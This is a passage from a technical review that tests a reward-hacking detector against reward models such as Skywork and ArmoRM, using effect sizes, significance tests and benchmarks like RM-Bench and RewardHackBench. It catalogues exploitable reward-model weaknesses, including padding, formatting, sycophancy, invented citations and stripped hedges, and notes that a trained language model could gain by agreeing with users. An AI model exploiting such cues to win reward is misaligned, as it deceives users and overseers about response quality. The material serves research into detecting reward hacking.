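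Chen and colleagues conclude that the opposing instructions left superficial differences, such as stock polite phrases, and that the models learned those instead of quality. They did not isolate these differences, so the pairs may instead have been too easy to teach the models anything. Their setting also differs from Nadaf's. The 0.99 is the accuracy of a language model during its own training, and Chen and colleagues took its rapid rise as part of a warning sign. Nadaf tested finished reward models on a diagnostic set, where high accuracy is expected and does not indicate hacking. The earlier result still applies to Nadaf's setting in one respect, because it shows that near-perfect preference accuracy can occur with almost no gain in response quality.

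The same paper has a measurement on ArmoRM that is closer to an accuracy check. To decide how strongly to steer, Chen and colleagues fixed the setting for the better responses and varied it for the worse ones. ArmoRM ranked 87.2% of the pairs as intended at the weakest setting and 99.8% at the strongest. The reward model didn't change, so the rise came entirely from the larger difference between the two responses. A high score on pairs that are "meant to be simple" is therefore partly a measure of how simple they are.

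### Which pairs could validate a detector

Nadaf's sentence refers to the probes used by the hacking detector, so it concerns more than general competence. If "confused" means unable to rank simple pairs, the accuracy figures support the sentence, at least for pairs like those in the set. But accuracy figures cannot validate the detector, whichever pairs they come from.

An accuracy check on the bias probes themselves can't confirm the detector's result, because both are calculated from the same differences in score. Accuracy here is the share of probes in which the neutral version scores higher than the biased one. If a model scores the longer version higher in every length probe, its accuracy on those probes is 0% and the detector reports a length bias. Requiring a pass would also do harm, because the most biased models would fail, and a researcher might set them aside as confused when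 they are the ones the detector is meant to find.

Some probes have no correct answer. Nadaf's formatting probes, for example, compare plain prose with the same content in headers and bullet points. An ideal reward model might score the two versions equally. If those scores differed by tiny random amounts, its accuracy would be about 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy is meaningful for the sycophancy probes, however, because one version corrects a false claim and the other agrees with it.

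Measuring accuracy on other pairs, as Nadaf must have done, avoids the circularity, but the measurement then doesn't involve the detector. The two accuracies would still be 93.5% and 94.2% if the detector reported biases at random.

### Sensitivity and false alarms

A detector's reliability can be measured by its sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Sensitivity is the share of real biases that it reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of cases without a bias in which it reports one.

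Suppose a researcher has 40 reward models and knows that 20 favour length and 20 do not. A detector reports a length bias in 18 of the first group and 5 of the second, so its sensitivity is 18/20, or 90%, and its false-alarm rate is 5/20, or 25%. All 40 models might have passed an accuracy check at 94%. They might equally have passed if the detector had reported a bias in 5 of the biased models and 18 of the others, which would be worse than guessing. A pass is compatible with any combination of the two rates, so it can't be used to estimate either one.

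The likelihood ratio of a report is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.90/0.25 = 3.6. How often a report is right also depends on how common the bias is. If 10 models in 100 favour length, this detector will report about 9 of them, along with 22 or 23 of the other 90, so fewer than a third of its reports will be correct.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured error rates like these for a different diagnostic. Attribution patching is a fast approximation to activation patching, and they designed a score to flag components where the approximation is badly wrong. They could check the flags against exact patching, which is slow but gives the right answer. On 3,600 cases in a small language model, the score caught 89% of the large errors, but it flagged 40% of all cases and only 36% of its flags were correct. Those figures imply a false-alarm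 rate of about 31%. Without the exact results, a user would have known that the score flagged 40% of cases, but not how many of those flags were wrong.

Passing an accuracy check makes it very unlikely that a reward model is scoring at random, which removes one source of false alarms. A model that scores at random will favour the biased version in both of two probes a quarter of the time, and the detector could mistake this for a preference. A researcher can count the remaining false alarms and the missed biases only by knowing beforehand which reward models have which biases, for example by planting them.

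## Running bias probes and reading their effect sizes

An accuracy check can't validate a hacking detector, so the detector's results need separate evidence. In Nadaf's experiments, that evidence is each reward model's scores on ten pairs of responses. A calculation short enough to do by hand shows that hardly any of the reported effects can be distinguished from chance.

### From two responses to an effect size

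The reward model scores both versions in a bias probe, the neutral one and the one with the cue, and the detector takes the difference

δ = r(biased) − r(neutral).

A positive δ means that the version with the cue scored higher. The detector repeats this for every pair written for that cue, then divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the differences:

d = mean(δ) / std(δ).

Cohen's d for paired data is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If three length probes give differences of −1, −2 and −3 points, the mean is −2, the standard deviation is 1, and d is −2. Because d has no units, it can be compared between Skywork and ArmoRM even though they use different score scales, but it doesn't show how many points the cue changes the score by.

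The library ships with probes for five cues, and Nadaf reports these results:

| Cue | Neutral version | Biased version | Pairs | Skywork d | ArmoRM d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | normal length | same content, 3 to 4 times as long | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | hedged | authoritative tone | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 |
| Formatting | plain prose | headers and bullet points | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 |
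| Sycophancy | corrects a false claim | agrees with it, with flattery | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 |
| Repetition | states a fact once | restates it three times | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |

Nadaf interprets the results to mean that Skywork penalises confidence and formatting, ArmoRM rewards both, and both models strongly penalise sycophancy. Nadaf warns that the samples are too small to show more than the direction of each effect, and calls the infinite values artefacts.

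### What d measures with two pairs

Statisticians conventionally call a d of 0.8 large, so −11.92 looks enormous. With only two pairs, though, d mostly reflects how similar the two differences are. If they are a and b, their standard deviation is |a − b|/√2, and so

d = (a + b) / (√2·|a − b|).

A model with differences of −0.10 and −0.11 gets a d of −14.8, while a model with differences of −5 and −10 gets −2.1, even though the cue lowers its scores about 70 times as much. ArmoRM's −11.92 means that one of its two sycophancy differences was about 13% larger than the other, and Skywork's −5.82 means that one was about 28% larger. These figures don't show that ArmoRM penalises sycophancy more heavily than Skywork does.

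The same formula casts doubt on the formatting results. A d of −0.95 from two pairs means one difference was nearly seven times the other, and a d of +0.91 means it was about eight times the other. So in both models, a single probe produced nearly all of the reported effect.

The formula above uses the standard deviation that divides by n − 1, where n is the number of pairs. Another common version divides by n, which gives d = (a + b)/|a − b|. Under that version, a d between −1 and 1 means that the two differences had opposite signs. Each model would then have preferred the formatted response in one probe and the plain response in the other, and the contrast between the models on formatting would depend on which probe had the larger effect.

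### Testing the results against chance

Agreement between two probes is weak evidence in any case, since two random differences share a sign half the time.

A t-test accounts for the size of the differences. If the standard deviation has n − 1 in its denominator, the test statistic is t = d·√n. The p-value is the probability of a t at least this far from zero if the cue has no average effect, assuming the differences follow a normal distribution. For ArmoRM on sycophancy, t = −11.92 × √2 = −16.9. A t of that size would be overwhelming evidence in a large sample, but with two pairs the p-value is only 0.038. If the standard deviation has n in its denominator, the right statistic is t = d·√(n − 1), and every p-value except the one for ArmoRM on length rises noticeably.

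| Result | d | p if std divides by n − 1 | p if std divides by n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, length | −1.13 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| ArmoRM, length | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Skywork, confidence | −2.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ArmoRM, confidence | +2.40 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Skywork, formatting | −0.95 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM, formatting | +0.91 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Skywork, sycophancy | −5.82 | 0.077 | 0.108 |
| ArmoRM, sycophancy | −11.92 | 0.038 | 0.053 |

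At most one result falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it isn't significant after correcting for the number of tests. With eight independent tests and no real effects, there is a 34% chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625, and ArmoRM's p-value of 0.038 is about six times that.

Nadaf does not specify which standard deviation the library uses, but the infinite values suggest that it divides by n rather than n − 1. In that case, the second column of p-values applies, and no result reaches 0.05. With a single pair, dividing by n gives a standard deviation of exactly zero, and dividing a nonzero mean by zero gives infinity in NumPy, a standard Python library that divides by n by default. Dividing by n − 1 would mean dividing zero by zero, for which numerical software normally returns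 "not a number". This isn't proof, because the code could also treat a single pair as a special case and return infinity directly. A user can check without reading the code, because the detector returns the individual differences and their standard deviation. For two pairs, the two versions of the standard deviation differ by a factor of 1.41.

These results don't show that the cues have no effect. With two pairs, |d| has to exceed 8.98 to reach p = 0.05 (using n − 1), so the test would miss almost any real bias.

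### How many pairs a probe needs

Nadaf advises users to supply at least 30 pairs of their own per cue and to report bootstrap confidence intervals. To compute an interval, a program draws 30 differences at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and recalculates d. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This doesn't work on the shipped probes because, with only two pairs, half of all draws pick the same pair twice, which makes the standard deviation zero and d infinite.

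Thirty pairs are enough to detect only large effects. A t-test on 30 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a true d of about 0.53. With a Bonferroni correction for ten tests (five cues and two models), the detectable effect rises to about 0.7. Detecting a d of 0.2 takes about 200 pairs even without a correction. Enlarging the set 10 to 30 times, as Nadaf suggests, would give most cues between 20 and 90 pairs, but a tenfold increase would give repetition only ten.

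The detector's labels may also be misleading. The sample output in Nadaf's package description marks a length effect as "SIGNIFICANT" without naming a test. With the three default length probes, a t-test would find the effect significant only if |d| were above 2.48.

### Hypothesis tests on 26 reward models

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula for d to many more pairs. It tested 26 reward models, including Skywork and ArmoRM, under ten changes to the text. Five alter the prompt, for example by adding typing errors or an irrelevant web link. The other five alter the responses through synonyms, greater length, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with formatting.

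Their d measures something different from Nadaf's. For each pair, they calculate the model's confidence in the better response, σ(margin), before and after the change, and subtract the second value from the first. A positive d therefore means that this confidence fell, not that the model rewarded the cue.

They also avoid the t-test's assumption that the differences are normally distributed. If a change has no effect, each difference was equally likely to have the opposite sign. Their program therefore flips the signs at random many times, recalculates t each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed t. With B rounds of random flips and c such results, the p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). This precaution matters for the two running examples, where the differences departed significantly from a normal distribution in seven of the ten tests for Skywork and nine of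 the ten for ArmoRM.

Sign flipping also makes the limits of tiny samples clearer. Two differences have only four possible sign patterns, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.5 even if both have the same sign. Getting below 0.05 requires at least six pairs, and with exactly six, all the differences must have the same sign.

With 26 models and ten changes there are 260 tests, and about 13 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if none of the changes had any effect. Zang and colleagues control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported effects that aren't real. The standard method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05·k/L, where k is its place in the order, and reports every effect up to that point. Zang and colleagues adapt the thresholds to groups of related tests. The standard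 method is less strict than Bonferroni's, but it also rejects all eight results in the table of p-values.

On the chat pairs of a harder benchmark, RM-Bench, ArmoRM's confidence fell significantly under two changes, synonyms (d = 0.35) and translation (d = 0.50). Skywork's fell significantly under six, with d from 0.17 to 0.44. The largest d for any model was 0.91, whereas five of Nadaf's eight finite values exceed 1 in absolute value. The two studies measure different things, but effects of the size Zang and colleagues found would be hard to detect with 30 pairs. Detecting a d of 0.35 with 80% power takes about 66 pairs.

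Lengthening both responses in a pair did not significantly reduce either model's confidence. The models could still have a length bias, because a model that adds 2 points to any long response would add them to both and leave the margin unchanged. A bias probe, which changes only one response, would detect this.

### Larger tests of single cues

The experiments by Fein and colleagues are closer in design to bias probes. For most cues, they used four collections of questions with known answers, which had 738 to 13,542 test items each and 27,315 in total. They also calculated bootstrap intervals. Three of the five reward models came from Skywork's later V2 series, one came from the Allen Institute for AI, and one was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller language model.

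One average per cue can mislead because a cue's effect can vary by subject. In one test of hedging, researchers put a phrase of doubt in front of wrong answers as well as correct ones. An ideal reward model should prefer the hedged version of a wrong answer. The Allen Institute's model did so for only 5.6% of items in a set of school mathematics questions, but for 62.6% in PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong answers. Thirty probes drawn from a single subject would therefore give a narrow confidence interval but a conclusion that fails in other subjects.

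The hedging results also bear on Nadaf's finding that Skywork penalises confidence, which Nadaf tentatively attributes to Skywork's training. When Skywork's V2 models ranked the plain answers correctly, they scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged one in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the questions. Both findings could be true, because the V2 models have different training data and adding a phrase of doubt differs somewhat from changing the tone. But Nadaf's finding rests on only two pairs and points the other way, so replicating it is a higher priority than explaining it.

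To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues compared a wrong answer to a mathematics question with two correct ones, a concise version averaging 171 words and a verbose version averaging 477. The DeBERTa model preferred the correct answer 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose, showing the familiar bias toward longer answers. The four newer models were 7.5 to 25 points less accurate with the verbose version. They appear to have overcorrected, sometimes preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

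The sycophancy test added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored it above the correct one in 24% to 63% of cases. The lowest rate came from a Skywork V2 model. If score differences are normally distributed, a 24% win rate for the sycophantic answer corresponds to a d of about −0.7. Based on this average, a detector would report that the model penalises sycophancy, but in about a quarter of cases a language model trained on its scores would still gain by agreeing with the user.

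Fein and colleagues also looked for two problems that the reward-lens detector doesn't cover: sensitivity to answer order and a preference for the style of particular language models. When the prompt listed the options in running text, one Skywork V2 model's accuracy on mathematics questions differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last. The order made no difference on BigBench, a mixed collection of tasks. To test for style preference, they correlated each reward model's scores on 4,800 responses with how typical the text was of each of ten language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A sample this large is enough to detect a weak association, but not to show that style causes the higher scores, because the responses also differed in content.

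*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduces *PreferenceHack*, a benchmark with 920 evaluation pairs per bias. Each pair sets a correct answer against a wrong one to which GPT-4o-mini has added extra length, a structured format or a positive tone. Because one answer is correct, accuracy is well defined, and with 920 pairs its margin of error is at most about 3 percentage points. When asked which answer was better, GPT-4o chose the correct one in 3.9% of the length pairs, 48.0% of the format pairs and 92.4% of the positive-tone pairs.

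These figures come from general-purpose language models acting as judges, not from reward models with a reward head, and they varied greatly with how the judge was asked. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 1.4% of the length pairs right when it compared the two answers directly, but 17.7% when it rated each answer separately, which is closer to how a reward model works. The results also lack a baseline of the judges' accuracy on the same wrong answers before GPT-4o-mini edited them, so readers can't tell how much of the failure the cue caused.

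### Edits that change more than the cue

A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't fix a probe whose two versions differ in more than the cue. Most large studies risk this problem because they use a language model to write one of the versions.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how unintended edits can bias an effect estimate. They tested whether starting a text with a vowel affects its score, which should make almost no difference to a reward model. They added typing errors to film reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite reviews to change whether they started with one. GPT-4o also corrected the errors without being asked. One review scored −7.6 before rewriting and −5.6 after, which would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the spelling caused the difference. As the researchers added more errors,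 the estimated effect of the vowel moved further from zero. Thousands of extra pairs would have narrowed the interval around the estimate without correcting this bias.

Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o first removes the property and then puts it back, and the comparison is between the two rewritten texts:

δ = r(rewritten twice, cue restored) − r(rewritten once, cue removed).

Both texts now have corrected spelling. Both rewrites of the review with typing errors scored −5.6, so the difference is zero, as it should be. Over the whole experiment, the estimate stayed near zero however many errors the originals contained. The method is also cheap, at about $60 for two rewrites of 25,000 reviews.

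Rewriting each response twice also tests the probes. If a rewrite changes only the cue, a second rewrite that changes the cue back should restore the original scores. Reber and colleagues switched the sentiment of a set of chatbot responses, then switched it back, and scored the results with ArmoRM. The final distribution of scores differed from the original, so the rewriting had changed something else that affects ArmoRM's scores.

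The correction assumes that rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and that their effect on the score adds to that of the cue. Spelling corrections meet the first condition fairly well, but changes in length often don't. Lengthening a response usually adds explanation and shortening it removes explanation, so the content changes along with the cue and the effect doesn't cancel. Fein and colleagues requested more explanation, more detail on each step and additional context in the verbose answers. Their length result therefore reflects elaboration, and some of the penalty could come from mistakes that the 8-billion-parameter model introduced while elaborating.

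The default reward-lens probes have a similar problem. A response can only become three or four times longer with identical content by padding or repeating itself, so the length probes may partly measure repetition. In the sycophancy probes, only the neutral version is correct, so a reward model that rewards accuracy and ignores flattery would score the biased version lower every time. The large negative values for both models may therefore show only that they score true statements higher.

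Four versions of each response would separate the effect of flattery from the effect of agreement: a correction with and without flattery, and an agreement with and without flattery. The effect of flattery is the difference in reward score between versions that make the same claim. For some cues, a simpler method is to add a fixed phrase to an unchanged answer, as Fein and colleagues did with their expression of doubt. Nothing else in the answer can change because no language model rewrites it.

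## Testing the same models on harder pairs

Ten bias probes are too few to show which cues Skywork and ArmoRM reward. Other researchers have tested both models on thousands of pairs, many designed so that the worse response looks better. Accuracy on these pairs is far below the 94% measured on the diagnostic set, and the models' errors contradict part of the results from Nadaf's detector.

### Nine pairs from one prompt

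*RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) measures a reward model's judgement of content separately from its preference for certain styles. The benchmark has about 1,300 prompts on general chat, programming, mathematics and safety, each with a correct response and an incorrect one. For chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then a version with a factual error, and people checked both. For programming and mathematics, the researchers sampled several GPT-4o answers and used unit tests or known solutions to pick one right and one wrong. For safety, the better response refuses a harmful request, or answers one that only sounds harmful, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game.

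These responses were long and formatted with Markdown. GPT-4o removed the formatting to make a plain detailed version, then summarised that version to make a concise one. In chat, the correct responses average 423 tokens with formatting, 351 without it and 40 when concise.

Three correct and three incorrect responses make nine pairs per prompt:

- In three easy pairs, the correct response has the richer style, for example a formatted correct answer against a concise wrong one.
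- In three normal pairs, both responses have the same style.
- In three hard pairs, the wrong response has the richer style.

A short added clause can make a reward model prefer a wrong sentence to a correct one. URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version made wrong by changing "superposition" to "entanglement". Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong sentence's score to 4.66.

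Comparing the three accuracies shows which style, if any, a reward model favors. A model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three kinds of pair, while one that always preferred the richer style would get 100% on easy pairs, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones.

### Skywork and ArmoRM on RM-Bench

In the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, Liu and colleagues report these scores for the two models:

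| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% | 64.7% |
| ArmoRM | 80.4% | 71.5% | 55.8% | 69.2% |

Chance accuracy is 50% throughout. Both models get more than a quarter of the normal pairs wrong, even though style favours neither response in those pairs. Part of the fall from 94% therefore comes from errors that are harder to spot rather than from style. On the hard pairs, Skywork does no better than chance and ArmoRM only slightly better.

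*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) ran the same version of Skywork on the hard pairs and split the results by subject. The model's accuracy was 33% in chat, 33% in programming and 37% in mathematics. In safety, it was 98% on requests the model should refuse and 86% on those it should answer. Weighting the four subjects equally, as RM-Bench does, gives about 49%, so two groups agree on the hard score. That is close to chance, but Skywork's choices aren't random, because outside safety it gives the wrong answer the higher score about two times in three when that answer has the richer style.

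ArmoRM's better result on hard pairs probably comes from the layers that Wang and colleagues added to an existing reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. In the original RM-Bench tests, the existing model scored 86.5% on easy pairs, 71.3% on normal ones and 43.3% on hard ones. ArmoRM uses the same hidden states but scores 12.5 points higher on hard pairs and 6.1 points lower on easy ones, with almost no change on normal pairs. This pattern is what we would expect if style affected ArmoRM's scores less but its judgement of content were no better. ArmoRM's correction for verbosity is a plausible cause, but its new layers were also trained on different data.

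### A conflict with the bias probes

Nadaf's detector found that Skywork penalises length and formatting, and that ArmoRM rewards formatting. On RM-Bench, both models do better when the correct response has the richer style, Skywork by 21 points and ArmoRM by 25. This is consistent with the detector's result for ArmoRM but not for Skywork. A model that penalised rich style should do better on hard pairs than on easy ones, and some do. For example, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model that RM-Bench used as a reward model, scored 69.4% on hard pairs and 57.5% on easy ones.

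The simplest explanation is that the detector is wrong about Skywork, since neither effect is distinguishable from chance. Both results could also be right, for several reasons.

The two tests lengthen responses differently. Nadaf's long versions are meant to be three to four times as long with the same content, whereas RM-Bench's detailed chat answers are about nine times as long as the concise ones and contain more information. A reward model could penalise padding but reward added detail.

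RM-Bench's easy and hard scores also combine length with formatting. Of the three easy pairs for each prompt, one adds detail, one adds Markdown and one adds both. A strong preference for detail could therefore hide a mild penalty for Markdown.

The detector averages differences in score, while RM-Bench counts wins. Suppose formatting raises the score by 1 point in nine of ten probes and lowers it by 12 in the other. The average effect is −0.3, so the detector reports a penalty, even though the formatted version won nine times out of ten.

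The effect of style can depend on the subject. InternLM2-20B-reward scored 92% on easy chat pairs and 24% on hard ones, which shows a very strong preference for rich style. In mathematics it scored 65% and 67%, which shows almost no preference. Two formatting probes can't represent a model whose preference for style varies this much between subjects.

A user could decide between these explanations for formatting with RM-Bench's own data. It includes every detailed response with and without Markdown, and GPT-4o was told not to change the content when removing the Markdown. That gives about 2,650 formatting probes, two for each prompt. Running the detector on them would show whether Skywork's average effect is still negative.

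### A suspicious score on the easy pairs

Skywork's score of 70.5% on easy pairs is odd because it is lower than its score on normal pairs. A consistent liking for rich style would raise the easy score above the normal one, and a consistent dislike would raise the hard score above it. Skywork shows neither pattern. An inconsistent taste could lower both scores, if rich style gained points on some prompts and lost them on others. But closely related reward models show no sign of this:

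| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, v0.2 | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| Skywork 8B, first version | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork 27B, v0.2 | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B trained on Skywork's v0.2 data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |

The last row comes from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026), which trained the model with five random seeds and found that its easy score hardly varied. The two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model differ by about 5,000 training pairs. Their normal scores are within 3 points of each other, as are their hard scores. A fault in the evaluation therefore seems a more likely cause of the 18.5-point gap on easy pairs than the change in training data. The published average of 64.7% also depends on the 70.5% easy score, so the 70.5% isn't a misprint in a single cell. If the true score is near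 89%, the gap between Skywork's easy and hard scores is about 40 points, not 21, and the conflict with the bias probes is greater.

Accuracy on hard pairs shouldn't be read alone. In the same paper, the researchers reweighted the training pairs to reduce the effect of style, then retrained the Gemma model. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on hard pairs but fell by 14.0 points on easy pairs and 1.5 points on normal pairs. The new model relied less on style but was no better at recognising a correct answer.

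### Scores on seven benchmarks

The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper compares reward models on seven benchmarks, including RM-Bench. The table adds two of Skywork's 2025 models, one very small and one the same size as v0.2.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Skywork v0.2 | ArmoRM | V2, 0.6B | V2, 8B (40M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | chat, safety and reasoning | 93.1 | 90.4 | 85.2 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | picking the best of several responses | 71.8 | 66.5 | 61.3 | 86.5 |
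| PPE Preference | real people's choices | 62.2 | 60.6 | 65.3 | 79.8 |
| PPE Correctness | answers that are clearly right or wrong | 62.5 | 60.6 | 68.3 | 87.2 |
| RMB | helpfulness and harmlessness, partly with several responses | 66.6 | 64.6 | 74.5 | 89.3 |
| RM-Bench | small errors and misleading style | 64.7 | 69.2 | 74.4 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | difficult knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code | 62.9 | 59.7 | 67.6 | 83.4 |

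Scores in different rows can't be compared directly. Each RewardBench 2 item has more than two responses, so guessing would score below 50%, and 71.8% there is a better result than 71.8% on pairs. PPE Preference records people's opinions, so the highest achievable score is well below 100%.

In the first two columns, only the RewardBench scores are close to Nadaf's figures of 93.5% and 94.2%. Both models score between 59% and 72% on the other six benchmarks. Skywork beats ArmoRM on every benchmark except RM-Bench, and that exception depends on Skywork's suspicious score on easy pairs. If Skywork had scored 89% on those pairs, its RM-Bench average would be 70.8%, ahead of ArmoRM's 69.2%.

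The smallest model scores 85.2% on RewardBench, lower than Skywork v0.2 and ArmoRM, and an accuracy check with a 90% pass mark would exclude it. Yet it beats both of them on five of the seven benchmarks.

Liu and colleagues found the same weak agreement across 31 leading open reward models. Models that score higher on RewardBench generally score higher on the other benchmarks, but as RewardBench scores rise from about 80% to above 90%, scores on the others may rise, fall or stay the same. They conclude that nobody should judge a reward model by a single benchmark. One reason for the weak agreement may be that the top models are too similar. Of the top 20 on RewardBench, 16 share a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Differences in their scores may reflect familiarity with RewardBench's kind of pair more than skill. Whether benchmarks agree with each other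 is a separate question from whether any of them predicts the results of training a language model.

### Hacks matched for length and structure

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues published RewardHackBench alongside their editing method, HARVE. It has 1,203 pairs covering 13 kinds of hack, and 784 of them concern law, policy or compliance. For these, two New York attorneys drafted or revised the questions and correct answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed the pairs. On average, a hacked response has 1.01 times as many words as the correct one, so length can explain little of the result. The other 419 pairs come from RewardBench's Chat Hard category and include fluent answers to a slightly different question.

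The team tested eight reward models on 967 of the pairs and reserved the rest for developing HARVE. They counted a tie as a failure. Average accuracy ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, and the best model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. The paper's list of models confirms that this is v0.2, the version Nadaf used. Its average of 84.07% covers a wide range:

| Kind of hack | What the worse response does | Skywork v0.2 |
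|---|---|---|
| Legalese padding | restates the answer in heavier legal language | 60.87% |
| Hedge stripping | removes words such as "likely" and "generally" | 62.86% |
| Missing elements | leaves out part of a legal test | 68.57% |
| Citation inflation | adds real citations that don't support the point | 71.64% |
| Made-up sources | cites invented cases | 85.48% |
| User-aligned reasoning | bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 98.57% |
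| Burden inversion | reverses who has to prove what | 100.00% |

Each kind of legal hack has only 62 to 70 test pairs, so these figures are rough. For legalese padding, 42 correct out of 69 gives a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. For burden inversion, 70 correct out of 70 gives a lower limit of 95%, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the two.

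The detector also flagged Skywork for penalising sycophancy and confidence. Skywork's score of 98.57% on user-aligned reasoning is consistent with a sycophancy penalty, although a preference for sound reasoning would produce the same score. Skywork preferred the hedged answer in 44 of the 70 hedge-stripping pairs, which is weak evidence of a confidence penalty. However, the hedges are appropriate, so a model that rewarded accuracy would prefer the hedged answers too.

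Skywork got 372 of the 419 RewardBench pairs right (89%) and 441 of the 548 new legal pairs (80%). RewardHackBench did not include ArmoRM, but it included FsfairX, the model that supplies ArmoRM's hidden states. FsfairX got 64% of the RewardBench pairs and 78% of the legal pairs right. Skywork's large lead over FsfairX therefore comes almost entirely from RewardBench, an older public benchmark, and the two are nearly level on the new pairs. ArmoRM's score could be higher or lower than FsfairX's.

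### Biases with no wrong answer

Some biases don't involve a mistake about the task. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also looked for social stereotypes in the five reward models they had tested on moral judgements, including Skywork and ArmoRM. They had picked models that rank highly on RewardBench, for the same reason researchers run an accuracy check, but they used the ranking only to decide which models were worth testing for bias.

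In one test, five reward models chose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of a short text, across 2,123 pairs from the StereoSet dataset. Skywork preferred the anti-stereotypical version in 49% of pairs overall. But it preferred the stereotype in 64% of the pairs about gender and the anti-stereotype in 57% of those about race, and these tendencies largely cancelled out. ArmoRM preferred the gender stereotype in 67% of pairs, the highest share of the five models.

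A second test, WinoGender, changed only the pronoun in sentences about people at work. ArmoRM showed no detectable preference, choosing the female version in 122 of 240 pairs, whereas Skywork chose the male version in 73% of them. So ArmoRM has the strongest gender bias of the five models on one test and the weakest on the other. Both tests are much larger than Nadaf's set of probes, so this disagreement isn't just noise. "Gender bias" covers more than one behaviour, and the same may be true of "length bias" or "formatting bias".

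The wording of the prompt also affects the results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork's preference for the male version fell from 73% to about 61%.

General accuracy did not reliably predict these results. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, morals and ethics, but −0.09 with the size of the gender bias on WinoGender. The scores also correlated with avoiding racial stereotypes (0.56), though this mostly reflected differences between model families. A high benchmark score is therefore informative about some biases but not others, and finding out which required testing for the biases directly.

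### Objections to the hard sets

A reward model might score low on a hard set because some of the set's labels are misleading. RM-Bench describes checking the original responses, but GPT-4o then produced the concise and plain versions, and shortening a response can remove the step that made it correct or the error that made it wrong.

Random labelling errors can't explain Skywork's results, though. If a model ranks a share a of pairs correctly and a share e of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is

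a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If one label in ten were wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 94% would still score 85%. For it to score 33%, as Skywork did on hard chat pairs, 69% of the labels would have to be wrong. The newer 8-billion-parameter Skywork model in the benchmark table agrees with 93.5% of the labels on hard pairs, so an error rate near 69% is very unlikely unless that model learned the same mistakes from its training data.

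Another objection is that style can be part of quality. Liu and colleagues note that people differ in the tone and level of detail they like, even when a question has a correct answer. Someone might reasonably prefer a 400-token explanation with one small error to a correct answer of 40 tokens. This weakens the case against a model that fails hard chat pairs. The objection is less convincing for mathematics, where the detailed response reaches the wrong result. It doesn't apply to normal pairs, where both responses have the same style, and Skywork and ArmoRM still get 26% and 28% of those wrong.

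The objection is strongest for legalese padding, Skywork's worst category in RewardHackBench. The hacked answer reaches the same legal conclusion as the original in heavier language. Most readers would probably prefer the plainer version, but that is a judgement about style. Reversing the burden of proof, however, is an error of law, and Skywork detected it every time. Its RewardHackBench average therefore combines failures to detect mistakes with disagreements about style, which should be reported separately.

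Newer reward models do far better on RM-Bench. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M scores 97.6% on easy pairs, 96.9% on normal ones and 93.5% on hard ones. It has as many parameters as v0.2 and its developers used the same Bradley–Terry loss, so neither model size nor a single linear reward head was the obstacle. The main change was the training data, which grew from about 77,000 pairs to 26 million curated ones plus others whose labels the team reversed.

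This progress doesn't change the accuracy check's results for the two older models, and it may not extend to every cue. The 3-billion-parameter V2 model beats v0.2 by 18.5 points on RM-Bench's hard pairs but averages 82.8% on RewardHackBench, slightly below v0.2's 84.1%.

### Searching for failures

Every set so far contains only the failures its designers thought of. *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to search for its own mistakes.

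To find a good response with a low score, they start with a language model trained to write preferred responses. At each step it proposes the k most likely next tokens, and the reward model scores the text so far with each of them added. The method chooses

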